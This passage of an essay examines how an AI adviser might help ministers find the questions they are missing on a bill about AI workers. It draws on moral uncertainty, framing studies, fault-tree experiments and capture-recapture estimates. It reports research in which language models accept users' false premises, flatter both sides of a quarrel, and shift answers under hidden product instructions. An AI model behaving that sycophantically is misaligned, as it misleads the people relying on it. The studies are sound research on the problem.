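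A capable adviser could often add such options itself, since it would know more engineering than the ministers do. But it would also need to know which options they would take. If the cabinet would never agree to hand the company over to its workers, studying how to do so could not change the cabinet's decision. Only the ministers can tell the adviser whether that refusal is final, or whether nobody has ever proposed the idea.

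Hearing of a possibility can be worth a lot even if nobody investigates it. In *The value of information and the value of awareness*, Quiggin (2013) calculates the value of becoming aware of a possibility separately from the value of learning whether it will occur. In his simplest case, two states of the world are equally likely and the decision maker has thought of only one. A plan made for that state alone yields 2 if the state occurs and 0 if it doesn't, or 1 on average. Someone aware of both states can choose a plan that yields x in either, where x is between 1 and 2. Someone who also knows which state will occur gets 2. Awareness is therefore worth x − 1 and information a further 2 − x. These always sum to 1, so information is worth less when awareness is worth more.

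The danger that companies will copy their workers to win elections is a case where awareness provides nearly all the benefit. Once a minister has heard of it, she can add a clause giving all the copies of one worker a single vote between them. She doesn't need to find out whether any company plans to do it. (Quiggin's model covers overlooked states of the world, such as this one, and not overlooked options, such as the redesign.)

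Information can also have negative value for people who misunderstand it because of what they are unaware of, as Galanis shows in *The value of information under unawareness*. It could harm the ministers in a simpler way. Suppose the chance of strong demand is only 0.3 and nobody has thought about suffering. Expansion looks unprofitable, so they hold back, which happens to be right. If they ask about demand and hear that it is strong, they expand, and with suffering counted they are 4 million worse off on average than if they hadn't asked.

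### Ranking under moral uncertainty

The adviser can't correct the ministers' values the way it corrects their probability estimates. But it could avoid relying on a single set of values by weighting several moral views by its confidence in each and ranking questions by their weighted average value across those views.

MacAskill and colleagues show how this would work with the example of a foundation head who has $10 million to spend. She could fund a malaria charity, which would provide 100,000 years of healthy human life, or campaigns against cages, which could improve conditions for 380 million hens. She is 99% sure that improving the hens' conditions has no moral value, and gives a 1% chance to the view that the improvement for each hen is worth a hundredth of a healthy human year. Weighted by that 1% chance, the campaigns are worth 38,000 human years, so she chooses the malaria charity.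 But if the 1% view is right, the campaigns are worth 3.8 million years, and she would gain 3.7 million by switching. Learning the answer to the moral question for certain is therefore worth 1% of that gain, or 37,000 years. The malaria charity provides a year of healthy life for $100, so she should be willing to pay up to $3.7 million for the answer.

The answer's value falls quickly as it becomes less reliable. If she thinks philosophers get such questions right 90% of the time, their opinion is worth about $2.3 million to her. At 75% it is worth about $300,000, and at 70% it is worth nothing. MacAskill and colleagues invented the moral figures, but they make a reasonable case that foundations and governments, which almost never pay for moral research, are missing something valuable.

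In the government's case, let w be the weight on the view that AI workers' suffering counts, and 1 − w the weight on the view that only profit counts. We keep the original two options and add a third question, about the moral issue itself. Learning the answer to each question with certainty is then worth the following, in millions.

| Weight w | Is demand strong? | Do the workers suffer? | Does their suffering count? |
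|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 3.7 | 0.2 | 1.3 |
| 0.5 | 5.6 | 8.8 | 5.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 8.8 | 0 |

The demand question ranks first if w is below about 0.31, and the suffering question ranks first if w is above that. Averaging over moral views therefore helps, because the suffering question can rank first even if most ministers think it more likely than not that only profit counts. But somebody has to choose w, and a minister who had never considered the matter might have chosen 0 if asked. If the adviser chooses w, it decides for itself how much AI systems matter, and therefore which question ranks first.

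The averaging also needs a common scale. The 120 million expresses suffering in units of profit, and a moral view may provide no such figure. Someone who thinks it simply wrong to own a being that suffers can rank the government's options without saying how much worse one is than another. MacAskill and colleagues would then use the Borda rule, which scores each option by its place in each view's ranking. If each view has its own scale but nobody can compare the scales, they recommend *variance voting*, which adjusts the scales so that views with equal weight have equal influence. They use the average payoff only when the views are comparable. An adviser therefore needs to know the structure of the moral views as well as their weights before it can estimate the value of any question.

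### What the ministers would want on reflection

Another reply is that the adviser should rank questions by what the ministers would care about if they had thought harder. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) illustrates the idea with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, although the diamond is in box B. Giving Fred box A wouldn't help him. Yudkowsky then imagines Fred as a hunter-gatherer who must decide what the code of a safe AI should look like. This Fred would have to answer "moral questions he doesn't know how to ask", which is roughly the ministers' position.

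Yudkowsky proposed that a superintelligence should act on the wishes humanity would share if people knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and had grown up further together. This is a form of what Bostrom calls *indirect normativity*. The EA Forum's *Indirect normativity* describes the approach as specifying an AI's values by reference to something like what a rational agent would value under ideal conditions, instead of writing them down directly.

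Coherent extrapolated volition is an extremely ambitious guide to action. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* recommends it only for people who are extremely confident that they can align an AI on complicated targets. Using it only to rank questions is much safer.

In Yudkowsky's terms, an extrapolation has a short *distance* if people would readily agree with it once somebody explained it, and a long one if it would leave them baffled. He thinks one person helping another should normally stay at short distances. An adviser could follow the same rule and list only questions whose importance the ministers would accept after a brief explanation. The ministers could then confirm for themselves that the adviser had understood them.

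But that rule would exclude some of the most important questions. Yudkowsky observes that even most American abolitionists in 1800 would have recoiled from interracial marriage. An adviser that raised only what they would readily accept would have left marriage law off its list. It seems better to include a few questions from more distant future selves and mark them as such. Yudkowsky would more readily let those selves warn people than direct them, and raising a question is closer to a warning.

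Somebody must still choose the method of extrapolation, including whose wishes go into it. Yudkowsky would start with the people alive today and let them decide later whether to extend citizenship to chimpanzees. AI workers would presumably start in the same position as the chimpanzees, and that choice is significant when the question is whether AI workers count. Yudkowsky hoped that a good enough first method could work out which method people would prefer. But he wrote that "One cannot bootstrap from a vacuum", and accepted that programmers would choose the starting point and that different starting points might lead to different ends.

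There may also be no single person a minister would become on reflection. *Too many cooks* (Horne 2022) imagines Greenie, who cares strongly about the environment. With full information, she might become a marine biologist, a green-technology banker or an eco-terrorist. Each of these ideal selves develops from her present values, and some would be horrified by the others. Horne concludes that the actual person is free to choose which ideal self has authority, so the principal still has to decide. *Machines learning values* (Petersen 2020) describes a similar difficulty for machines, because judging one final value against another seems to require some further standard.

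Other critics doubt that there is a single goal to find. *Positive Alignment* (2026) does not assume that human flourishing leads to one coherent endpoint, and *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) rejects the idea of a hidden goal that AI should help humanity discover. These objections are serious for a machine that has to choose a future, but less so for an adviser listing questions, because a question can be worth listing even if only some of a minister's possible future selves would care about the answer.

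The adviser might also look for questions that matter on almost any values. *Position* (2026) argues that accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules are preconditions for nearly every set of goals, so an AI can be held to them before anyone works out what humanity would ultimately want. Similarly, a minister has reason to ask "Could we reverse this law if it went wrong?" whether they care about growth, elections or suffering. Such questions are a good start but won't always be enough. In the table, neither the demand question nor the welfare question has value at both ends, w = 0 and w = 1.

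### Asking about values first

The adviser could begin by asking the ministers how much the suffering of AI workers matters to them compared with money. Ranking by the formula alone would never lead it to ask this, because the moral question doesn't come first at any value of w, even though the order of the other two questions depends on w. But the table's figures are for a definitive answer to the moral question, which could take years to find, while asking the ministers for their current view takes a minute. A rough answer is enough, since the adviser only has to know whether w is above or below about 0.31.

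The adviser would still have to choose to ask about the importance of suffering rather than other value judgements, such as how much to care about people a century from now. It can choose by testing how the judgements affect the ranking. If there are ten judgements with two plausible settings each, there are 1,024 combinations, and an AI system could rank the questions under all of them almost instantly. It would then ask the ministers about the judgements that most often change which questions rank highest. This is a good reply to the objection that the adviser can only repeat the principal's framing, because the adviser could discover that the importance of suffering affects the ranking even if no minister had mentioned it.

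For this method, the adviser needs a sensible collection of moral views to try, but it doesn't have to decide which of them is right. Including every view that anyone could hold would force it to ask whether the office printers matter morally, while including only views common among ministers might lead it to overlook the AI workers. Like the adviser's draft questions, the collection could also miss a view that nobody has yet put into words.

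The ministers also have to answer, which may be hard. Few people can readily say how much profit they would give up to spare an AI worker some pain, and the wording of the question could easily influence their answer. The adviser could offer them specific choices instead, such as whether they would accept a 5% fall in profit to be sure that no worker suffered. If they refuse to choose, it can give them two lists, one for ministers who count the suffering and one for those who don't, and they will have to decide which to read first.

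## How the wording of a request shapes the answer

A minister who has told the adviser what she values can still build an assumption into her request. If she asks, "What should I be asking about keeping AI workers productive?", she assumes that productivity is the goal. Researchers have measured how often people put assumptions into their questions to search engines and chatbots, and how readily language models answer as if those assumptions were correct.

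### The narrow search effect

Someone who thinks caffeine is healthy tends to search for its benefits, finds pages about them, and goes on thinking it is healthy. *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (Leung and Urminsky, 2025) reports 21 studies testing this pattern, with 9,906 participants.

To test whether people's beliefs affect their search terms, researchers asked 768 people to rate their beliefs about topics such as caffeine, crime and bitcoin, then write the search term they would use to learn more. A research assistant who didn't know the hypothesis judged whether each term leaned towards a particular answer. Most didn't, and the share that did ranged from 9% for crime rates to 34% for the economic effects of coronavirus. On every topic, the lean correlated weakly with the writer's own belief (0.13 to 0.24). The correlation was stronger, 0.34,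 among 713 people who picked a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about. Only 8% of them said they had been trying to confirm what they already believed.

Slanted search terms changed what people believed. Leung and Urminsky randomly assigned 1,658 people to search Google for one of two opposite phrases, such as "Nuclear energy is good" or "Nuclear energy is bad". Afterwards the two groups' beliefs differed in the direction of the phrase on all six topics, by 0.29 standard deviations for crime rates and 1.39 for nuclear energy. In a follow-up, 251 people saw the same mixed results about caffeine under different search terms, and their beliefs didn't differ. So the phrases affected beliefs by changing the results people saw.

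Chatbots had a similar effect. When 774 people read ChatGPT's answer to one of the slanted phrases, the gap was about half a standard deviation for gas prices, crime and nuclear energy. The paper gives 0.1 for caffeine and calls it highly significant, but with fewer than 200 people per topic, one of those must be a misprint. ChatGPT's answers did mention the other side, but Urminsky explained in Chicago Booth Review's *Should AI Disagree with You?* (2026), a podcast interview, that it tended to give about three paragraphs on what the user had asked and then a caveat, and that the caveat wasn't enough. An adviser could easily do the same to the minister by suggesting nine questions about productivity and a tenth about suffering.

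The effect also extended to people's choices. In a study of 346 students in the Netherlands, 52% of those who had searched for caffeine's benefits took home a caffeinated energy drink instead of a decaffeinated one, compared with 36% of those who had searched for its risks.

In another study, better wording made people's earlier views persist less after a search, but most of the persistence had other causes. The 751 participants rated caffeine before and after searching with either their own term or "caffeine health benefits and risks". Among those who used their own term, a person who started one point more favourable than another finished 0.64 points more favourable. With the balanced term, the difference was 0.55 points.

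### Reminding people, or changing the tool

Leung and Urminsky had some of 130 participants run a second search, and those participants ended up no further from their original beliefs than people who searched once. The study is small, but it counts against the idea that a minister can start with a clumsy request and improve it round by round.

Reminding people to consider first how the opposite search might have changed their minds worked better. In a study of 431 people, those who had searched for caffeine's benefits finished 1.67 points more favourable towards it, on a seven-point scale, than those who had searched for its risks. With the reminder, the gap was 0.87 points. That is a decent result for one reminder, but about half the gap remained, and a minister at her desk has no experimenter to prompt her.

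Leung and Urminsky had more success when they changed the tool. They asked 793 people to write a question about how age affects mental abilities, and put it to a chatbot that ran on ChatGPT. Without telling the participants, they instructed half of the chatbots to give the most relevant and accurate answer, and the other half to give a balanced answer with several perspectives. Both kinds of answer were about 250 words long. People who got the balanced answers were more positive about ageing (3.98 against 3.40, a gap of roughly 0.4 standard deviations). They found their answers just as useful and relevant as the other group did.

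The study shows that one line of hidden instructions can change people's beliefs without making them like the product less. Whether this is encouraging or alarming depends on who writes the instructions. The study doesn't show which group was closer to the truth. Leung and Urminsky expect smaller effects where people hold strong views. Few voters have strong views about AI workers yet, so an early list of questions might influence them more than a later one.

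### How often models accept a premise

A good adviser would notice the slant in a request and say so. *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models do this, using 11 models that included GPT-5, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. The paper studies *social sycophancy*, which means protecting a user's self-image more than is warranted. One form of it is accepting the user's framing without question.

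The models accepted the framing of 88% of 3,027 ordinary requests for advice, while people who had answered the same requests accepted it 60% of the time. The human figure suggests that accepting a premise is often right, since people don't want an adviser that disputes everything. Cheng and colleagues therefore also tested the models on 3,777 statements from an online advice forum that rest on shaky assumptions, such as "I think my partner doesn't care about me". The models left the assumption unchallenged in 86% of cases. GPT-5 did so in about 95%, even though OpenAI had said it was less sycophantic.

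Those judgements are partly a matter of taste. Questions of fact give a cleaner test, and Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, collected about 13,000 claims that people had already checked. They worded each in five ways. The mildest version asks whether the Great Sphinx is east of the Nile (it isn't), and the strongest demands a comprehensive report confirming that it is. The models, all with step-by-step reasoning switched on, rejected false claims this often:

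| Model | Neutral question | Demand for a report |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85% | 61% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 59% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 79% | 63% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 79% | 53% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 79% | 30% |

Reasoning raised overall accuracy by only 2 to 11 points. Sathyanathan and colleagues read 240 of the failures and found that in 43% the model had picked out supporting facts, dropped contrary ones or misrepresented the evidence. Part of the drop in the table may come from models following instructions, since a demand for a report is an instruction as well as a claim. But some models did noticeably worse even when the user only mentioned having heard that the claim was true, with Qwen 3 32B falling from 79% to 71%.

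A much smaller experiment, *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026), tested one 7-billion-parameter model on 25 facts. The model made 18 errors when the wording presupposed a falsehood, and between one and four with each of four other wordings. In most cases, then, the model could give the right answer, but whether it did depended on the wording.

Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, avoid the need for a right answer. They add a hint to a question, such as "I'm certain it's true", then run the same question with the opposite hint. The score is

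S = log₁₀ [P(agree | hint in favour) / P(agree | hint against)],

where "agree" means giving one chosen answer, such as "yes". A score of 0 means the hints made no difference, and a score of 1 means the model gave that answer ten times as often when the hint favoured it. On moral disputes, Mistral Large 3 averaged 0.52, or about 3.3 times as often, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.13, or about 1.3 times. The form of the hint mattered a lot. When Llama 4 Scout had to say which of two answers was better, confident commands produced a score of 1.83, while hints phrased as questions had almost no effect.

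### What an open request leaves in

These results mostly favor the meta-question, "Which questions should I be asking you?" If models do best with neutral wording, it should work well, because it presupposes very little, takes the form of a question and doesn't hint at the answer. But the studies tested claims and personal conflicts, so it is still a guess that more neutral wording also improves a model's list of questions.

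Neutral wording also can't supply knowledge a model lacks. Even when Sathyanathan and colleagues simply asked whether a claim was true, the reasoning models failed to reject 15% to 21% of the false claims.

In practice, the minister will send the meta-question with a bill that calls the AI systems "workers" and devotes forty of its fifty pages to output. She has to attach something, because the adviser needs to know her aims and options before it can rank any questions. A sensible precaution is to ask twice, first with a bare description of the situation and then with the full brief. If the question of suffering is third on the first list and missing from the second, she has learned that her brief changed the answer.

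She could also have someone write a third request from the AI workers' side. Bhalla and Gligorić's method works similarly, as does the reminder that halved the gap in the caffeine study. This might take her an hour, but it only addresses framing she can notice.

### Framing the minister didn't write

The request for questions may come at the end of a long conversation. Suppose the minister has the adviser draft the ownership clause in the morning, then asks after lunch what she has missed. By then, the conversation contains several thousand words of evidence that she cares about ownership. Sinha (2026) found in *SycoBench-600* that AI assistants vary substantially in how well they resist pressure from users, and that a model that readily changes its answer doesn't necessarily do so for the right reasons.

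Repeated asking can narrow the list of questions an AI adviser suggests. If a minister always follows up on the economic questions, and each time the adviser replaces a fifth of the remaining other questions with more economic ones, only about a third (0.8⁵) of the other questions are left after five rounds. She can easily fix this by starting a new conversation, if she remembers to do it.

Stored memory is harder to clear. Many chatbots keep notes on a user between conversations, so a minister who has asked about growth for two years may get growth questions even in a new conversation. Urminsky compares the effect of a question's wording with two older worries about the internet. In a *filter bubble*, a platform learns what interests someone and shows them more of it without being asked. In an *echo chamber*, people choose the sources that suit them. Memory could create a filter bubble even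 when the meta-question is worded neutrally. But an adviser also learns what the minister values through memory, so wiping it would lose useful information. She could switch it off for one of her two lists and leave it on for the other.

The contractor who built the adviser may also have given it hidden instructions. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, give some idea of how much a product can differ from the model underneath. They took 1,000 posts from the ELEPHANT collection in which the writer describes a quarrel and readers had judged the writer to be at fault. They sent each post to four models through the programming interface that developers use, and also through the consumer app. The models accepted the writer's framing at these rates:

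| Model | Programming interface | Consumer app |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 63% | 93% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 45% | 60% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 62% | 63% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 63% | 59% |

A 30-point gap for ChatGPT is very large, given that the posts were identical. Klem and Peters mention hidden instructions and memory among the possible causes but couldn't tell which of them, if either, was responsible. The reported rates of accepting the framing are probably too high. An AI model did the scoring, and in a sample of 100 replies it counted 53 as accepting the framing, while two human raters counted 31 and 36. If it overcounted equally for both versions of each product, the gaps could still be about right.

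Newer models have replaced all of these, and the next version may behave quite differently. A government should therefore test the adviser its ministers will use, because a safety report on the underlying model could miss most of what the contractor added.

### Dai's worry about different answers

Finally, the choice of adviser can shape the answer. In the exchange about the $1 billion, Dai's correspondent set out the view that today's Claude already reasons better about philosophy than the US president, Elon Musk or the general public, so people should hand philosophical thinking to AIs. Dai replied that AIs might give very different answers to different people, and asked whether anyone knew what Grok, the chatbot made by Musk's company, was telling Musk about philosophy.

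Nobody in the exchange answered that, but there is evidence that a single model will tell different people different things. Cheng and colleagues took 1,591 quarrels and had GPT-4o retell each from the point of view of the person in the wrong. They then asked the 11 models to judge both versions. On average, the models told *both* parties that they weren't in the wrong in 48% of cases. When Klem and Peters repeated the test through the programming interface, the rate was 82% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 11% for Gemini 3 Flash. (DeepSeek's app did much better, at 43%, so consumer products aren't always the more flattering ones.)

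Suppose an employers' federation and a campaign for AI workers each ask their own AI adviser what parliament should consider first. The employers get a list that starts with investment, and the campaigners get one that starts with suffering. Each side then presents its list in parliament as advice from a neutral machine.

Some of that difference would be legitimate, because the two groups want different things. But an adviser's factual estimates shouldn't depend on who is asking. If it tells the employers that the chance of AI workers suffering is 1% and tells the campaigners 40%, at least one group is getting a bad estimate, probably the one it hoped for. Nobody may ever find out whether AI workers suffer, so both groups could go on believing what they were told for years.

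A cabinet can protect itself fairly well by agreeing on one description of the problem, sending it from one account and letting every minister read the reply. Voters can't do that, since they will each ask the chatbot they already use, with their own history stored in it. Many will have chosen that chatbot because they liked its answers.

### Who would have to choose broad answers

One reply, from Urminsky, is that narrow answers are a design choice that designers can change. Urminsky thinks chatbots have made this easier to accept. People used to treat Google's results as *the* results, but they have watched OpenAI release a chatbot, hear that it was too flattering, and change it.

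Several methods already reduce the effect of wording to some extent. Microsoft's AI-assisted version of Bing turned the search "nuclear energy is good" into one for the pros and cons of nuclear energy, but it didn't do this consistently. Leung and Urminsky still found the narrow search effect when people used it to look up caffeine. When Cheng and colleagues told GPT-4o to generate two opposite perspectives, the share of shaky assumptions it left unchallenged fell from about 84% to 21%.

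Bhalla and Gligorić found that telling models not to be sycophantic helped some of them a little and made others worse. It worked better to show the models ten examples of considering what the answer would be if the user had assumed the opposite. This brought the sycophancy score close to zero for most models, but Claude Haiku 4.5, which already tended to answer against its users' hints, did so even more. Training may be harder than prompting, since a small Llama model that Cheng and colleagues trained specifically to challenge users' framing hardly improved.

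AI companies are the obvious ones to make the choice, since one decision of theirs reaches every user, but their incentives are mixed. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that sycophantic answers made people less willing to repair their quarrels and increased their trust in the AI, which gives companies a reason to supply more of them. But in the human ratings that companies use in training, Cheng and colleagues found a preference for answers that were more validating and less direct, not for answers that were more accepting of the user's framing. Challenging a premise may therefore hurt a company less than its product managers fear. When Leung and Urminsky asked 101 people about a "Search Broadly" button, 84% were interested, though interest in a hypothetical button may not predict use.

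A government is a large customer, so it needn't wait for the companies to act. Its contract could require the adviser to work from at least two opposed starting points whenever it is asked which questions to ask, and could allow ministers to read the contractor's instructions to the adviser. A procurement official would have to think of these terms before the contract was signed.

Even an adviser that considers a broad range of views mainly corrects bias within the question it was asked. If asked about AI workers' productivity, it would give the case for and against letting companies own them, with figures on both sides. That answer could be perfectly balanced and still not mention elections.

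## Whether the principal can tell that the list is complete

A minister can ask why each question on her adviser's list matters, check the figures behind it and cross it out if it seems silly, but she can't do this with a question the adviser left out. If the list covers wages, ownership and suffering but not elections, nothing on the page looks wrong.

Heuer (1999), in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, warned the CIA's analysts about the same asymmetry. People notice what a report contains, but they have to make a conscious effort to think about what it should contain and doesn't. To act sensibly, the minister needs some idea of how much is missing from the list, even if she can't name the missing questions. She can vote if the list has 95% of what matters, but she should keep looking if it has only 60%.

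### The car that won't start

In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein tested how well people judge what a list leaves out (described in Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980, *Facts vs. Fears*). They gave college students a *fault tree*, a diagram that divides a failure into its possible causes, for a car that wouldn't start. The full tree had six branches, including the battery and the ignition, and a seventh for "all other problems". The students estimated how many of every 100 such failures belonged to each branch.

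The researchers showed two of the three groups a tree with three of its six branches removed. They told everyone that the named branches probably didn't cover every possibility. The causes on the missing branches belonged under "all other problems", so that category's share should have risen to match. Fischhoff and colleagues later repeated part of the study with professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years' experience.

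| Group | Branches removed | Correct share for "all other problems" | Share they gave it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 93 students | None | | 7.8% |
| 29 students | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel, engine | 61.1% | 22.7% |
| 13 mechanics | None | | 6.0% |
| 16 mechanics | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 44.1% | 21.5% |

("Correct" here means consistent with the estimates of the group that saw the full tree.)

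Most of the students must have known that batteries go flat. Yet those whose diagram left out the battery put less than a quarter of the failures under "all other problems", while those who saw the full tree attributed 26% to the battery alone. The ministers are in a worse position, because they may never have heard of what their list leaves out.

Slovic and colleagues call the mechanics almost as insensitive to the gaps as the students. That seems a little harsh, because the mechanics moved 41% of the share that should have gone to "all other problems" when those three branches were removed, while the students moved 16%. The groups of mechanics were tiny, but *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* also reports that people who knew more about a subject made smaller errors of this kind, though they still made them.

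In a second study, people who saw a shortened tree also gave a lower overall probability that a car would fail to start. A short list of questions could likewise make the ministers' bill look safer than it is.

### Why people overlook the gap

At least three explanations are possible. People may forget causes they can't see. They may also be unsure where a cause belongs, so that a corroded battery cable ends up under "starting system" when the battery branch is missing. Or they may trust whoever drew the diagram to have included the main causes. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested all three by varying how credible the tree's origin seemed, and by separately watching people think of causes and sort them into branches.

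Forgetting was a problem throughout, and unclear branches made it worse. Trust explained none of the error, even though the participants had definite ideas about what a credible tree looks like. This suggests that scepticism may not be enough to protect ministers. A minister who distrusts her adviser but can't think of elections will underestimate how much is missing, just as a trusting one would.

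Thinking of more causes does help. In a 1988 study by Laurette Dubé-Rioux and Edward Russo, managers' estimates improved when they had to come up with further causes themselves. Heuer similarly advises analysts to bring together people with different backgrounds and collect every possibility, however remote, before judging any of them. A minister could do this with her officials before deciding how far to rely on the adviser's list.

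The exercise works best for things people know but haven't brought to mind, like the battery. It helps much less with things they don't know about, because they have nothing to recall. The officials might add pensions, tax and insurance to the list and become more confident that it was complete, even though it could still omit things none of them knew about.

### Estimating what two lists miss

Ecologists face a similar problem when they estimate how many fish live in a lake, and their method, called *capture-recapture*, also works with questions. They catch some fish, mark them, put them back and later catch a second batch. If 80% of the second batch carry marks, the first catch was probably about 80% of all the fish.

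Suppose two advisers study the bill separately. One lists 40 important questions and the other lists 30, with 24 in common.

1. The first adviser found 24 of the second adviser's 30 questions, or 80%.
2. If those 30 are a fair sample of all the important questions, the first adviser found about 80% of the total.
3. Its 40 questions are therefore about 80% of the total, which makes the total 40 × 30 / 24 = 50.
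4. The two lists together contain 40 + 30 − 24 = 46 different questions, so about 4 are missing.

The minister can do this sum without knowing anything about the missing questions, but somebody has to decide when two questions are the same. "Should copies vote?" and "How many votes does one program get?" could count as one question or two, and if a stricter reader found only 20 matches, the estimated total would be 60. The method also can't show which questions are missing, and the most important one might be among the four.

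The assumption in the second step is a much bigger weakness. Suppose there are another 20 important questions that neither adviser would ever produce, perhaps because they require a concept that neither has. The two lists would not change, so the estimate would still be 50, but the true total would be 70. The minister would have 66% of the questions while believing she had 92%.

The estimate can be far too low even when each adviser could find every question. Suppose there are 40 easy questions, each of which an adviser has a 90% chance of finding, and 60 hard ones, each with a 10% chance. On average, each adviser lists 42 questions, and 33 appear on both lists. The estimated total is 42 × 42 / 33, or about 53, but the true total is 100. Both advisers found most of the easy questions, and that overlap makes their lists look more complete than they are.

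The estimate can also be too high if one adviser concentrates on economics and the other on ethics, because few of their questions will match. With AI advisers, though, the bigger risk is that they resemble each other too closely.

### How alike AI advisers are

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, put 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 language models and sampled 50 answers to each request from each model. They scored how similar two answers were by converting each into a list of numbers and comparing the lists, where 1 means identical. For the 25 models they discuss in detail, answers from different models had average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82. Asked for a metaphor about time, most of the models wrote that time is a river. Jiang and colleagues warn that combining several models may not add real variety.

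A later re-examination makes this less alarming. Jiang and colleagues compared their scores with those for pairs of answers to *different* requests, which score between 0.1 and 0.2. But any two sensible answers to the same request share a subject and much of their vocabulary. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) found that answers expressing different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, typically scored about 0.7. Between 20% and 32% of such pairs scored above 0.8, the level Jiang and colleagues had treated as a sign of convergence. Some convergence remained, since the original pairs from Jiang and colleagues passed 0.8 two to three times as often. Neither study compared the models with people.

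For the ministers, the rare answers matter more than the average. When Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 newer models, 80.5% of the answers mentioned a river, but there were 37 different comparisons in total. Of those, 26 appeared only when a model offered several metaphors rather than one. This is mildly encouraging for the meta-question, which asks for a list. It also suggests that asking many times would help. A question that appears in only 1% of an adviser's lists has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 300 of them, which an AI adviser can write in a morning. But somebody would then have to notice the one good question among thousands of ordinary ones.

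Rewording the request helped only partly. Schaeffer and colleagues told models to think of the metaphor that most language models would produce and then choose a different one. Among the answers the researchers could classify, the share using the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%, but the number of distinct ideas did not clearly rise.

Models also make the same mistakes, which is closer to two advisers overlooking the same question. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models agreed on their mistakes more often, even when they came from different companies. Faulty answer keys could explain some of this, because two good models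 will agree on a correct answer that the key marks as wrong. If the pattern extends to lists of questions, better advisers will each miss fewer questions, but comparing their lists will reveal less about what they both miss.

### What shared errors do to the estimate

Choosing advisers from different companies may do little to stop them from accepting the same false claims. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) tested 15 models from five families on judging whether claims were true. In one analysis, which read the judgements from the models' internal activity, the correlation between two models' errors was 0.36 within a family and 0.26 across families. The chance that both accepted the same false claim barely changed, at 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them. In a second analysis, that chance was slightly higher across families.

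Their formula for shared errors also applies to omissions. If the advisers miss an important question with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their omissions, the chance that both miss it is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

Suppose there are 50 important questions. One adviser lists 40 of them and the other 30, so p₁ = 0.2 and p₂ = 0.4. The correlations Gorbett and colleagues measured would then have the following effect.

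| Advisers | Correlation | Questions both miss | Missing questions according to capture-recapture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Different families | 0.26 | 6.5 | 1.7 |
| Same family | 0.36 | 7.5 | 1.1 |

More similar advisers miss more of the same questions, which makes fewer questions appear to be missing. These correlations come from judgements about true and false claims, and lists of questions might behave differently. But Gorbett and colleagues point out that existing methods for estimating error rates from agreement generally need independent errors, so they fail when models share their mistakes. Adding more advisers may not help much either. Gorbett and colleagues cite a 2026 result by Kohli, in which a panel of nine leading AI judges provided about as much independent information as two votes.

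Engineers call this *common-mode failure*. The Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama had five emergency cooling systems so that the failure of one wouldn't matter. Slovic and colleagues describe how a single fire damaged all five because their control cables ran close together. AI advisers from five companies can fail together for a similar reason if they all learned from much the same text.

### Lists that people write first

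People could provide a second sample that depends less on what AI models have in common. Kim and colleagues cite Wenger and Kenett, who found that people's answers on creative tasks differ from one another much more than language models' do.

In the earlier case, the true total is 70, and 20 of those questions are beyond both AI advisers. Now a group of officials, working without AI, lists 21 important questions. If they are as likely to think of a question that the advisers would miss as of any other, about 14 of the 21 will be among the advisers' 46. Capture-recapture with the officials' list as the second sample then gives 46 × 21 / 14 = 69, which is close to the true total. Although the officials' list is less than half as long as the advisers', it reveals a gap that the advisers couldn't have found by comparing their own lists, and it supplies seven questions that they missed.

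That example assumes conditions that favor the officials. People find some questions easier to think of than others, and AI models learned from people, so the officials and the advisers are likely to miss the same questions. If nobody has the concept that a question requires, both will miss it, and the estimate will again be too low. If the officials include trivial questions that the advisers sensibly left out, each of these will look like evidence of a gap, and the estimate will be too high. Somebody should remove the trivial questions from both lists before counting, preferably without knowing who wrote them.

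The officials also have to write their list before they see the adviser's. Students whose tree lacked the starting system, ignition and mischief branches blamed fuel for 31% of the failures, compared with 19% among those who saw the full tree. An official who has just read a polished list about productivity may likewise devote too many questions to productivity.

Such independence is already becoming hard to find. Schaeffer and colleagues discarded the metaphors they had collected from people in a small pilot study because they suspected that language models had written most of them. Officials who have used AI every day for ten years might produce a list much like the adviser's even when they write it without AI. Lists that people wrote before they began using AI daily would be a better sample.

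If one of those older lists was published in 2026, the advisers have probably read it, in which case a match shows only that they remember it. Keeping a list secret makes it a better test but a less useful source of questions. One compromise would be to publish most of the questions and keep the rest secret, so that a future government can check how many of the secret ones its adviser finds. But the secret questions would have to be ones that could stay out of public debate until then without much harm, so they would be a slightly unrepresentative sample of the important ones.

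### Lists that only look complete

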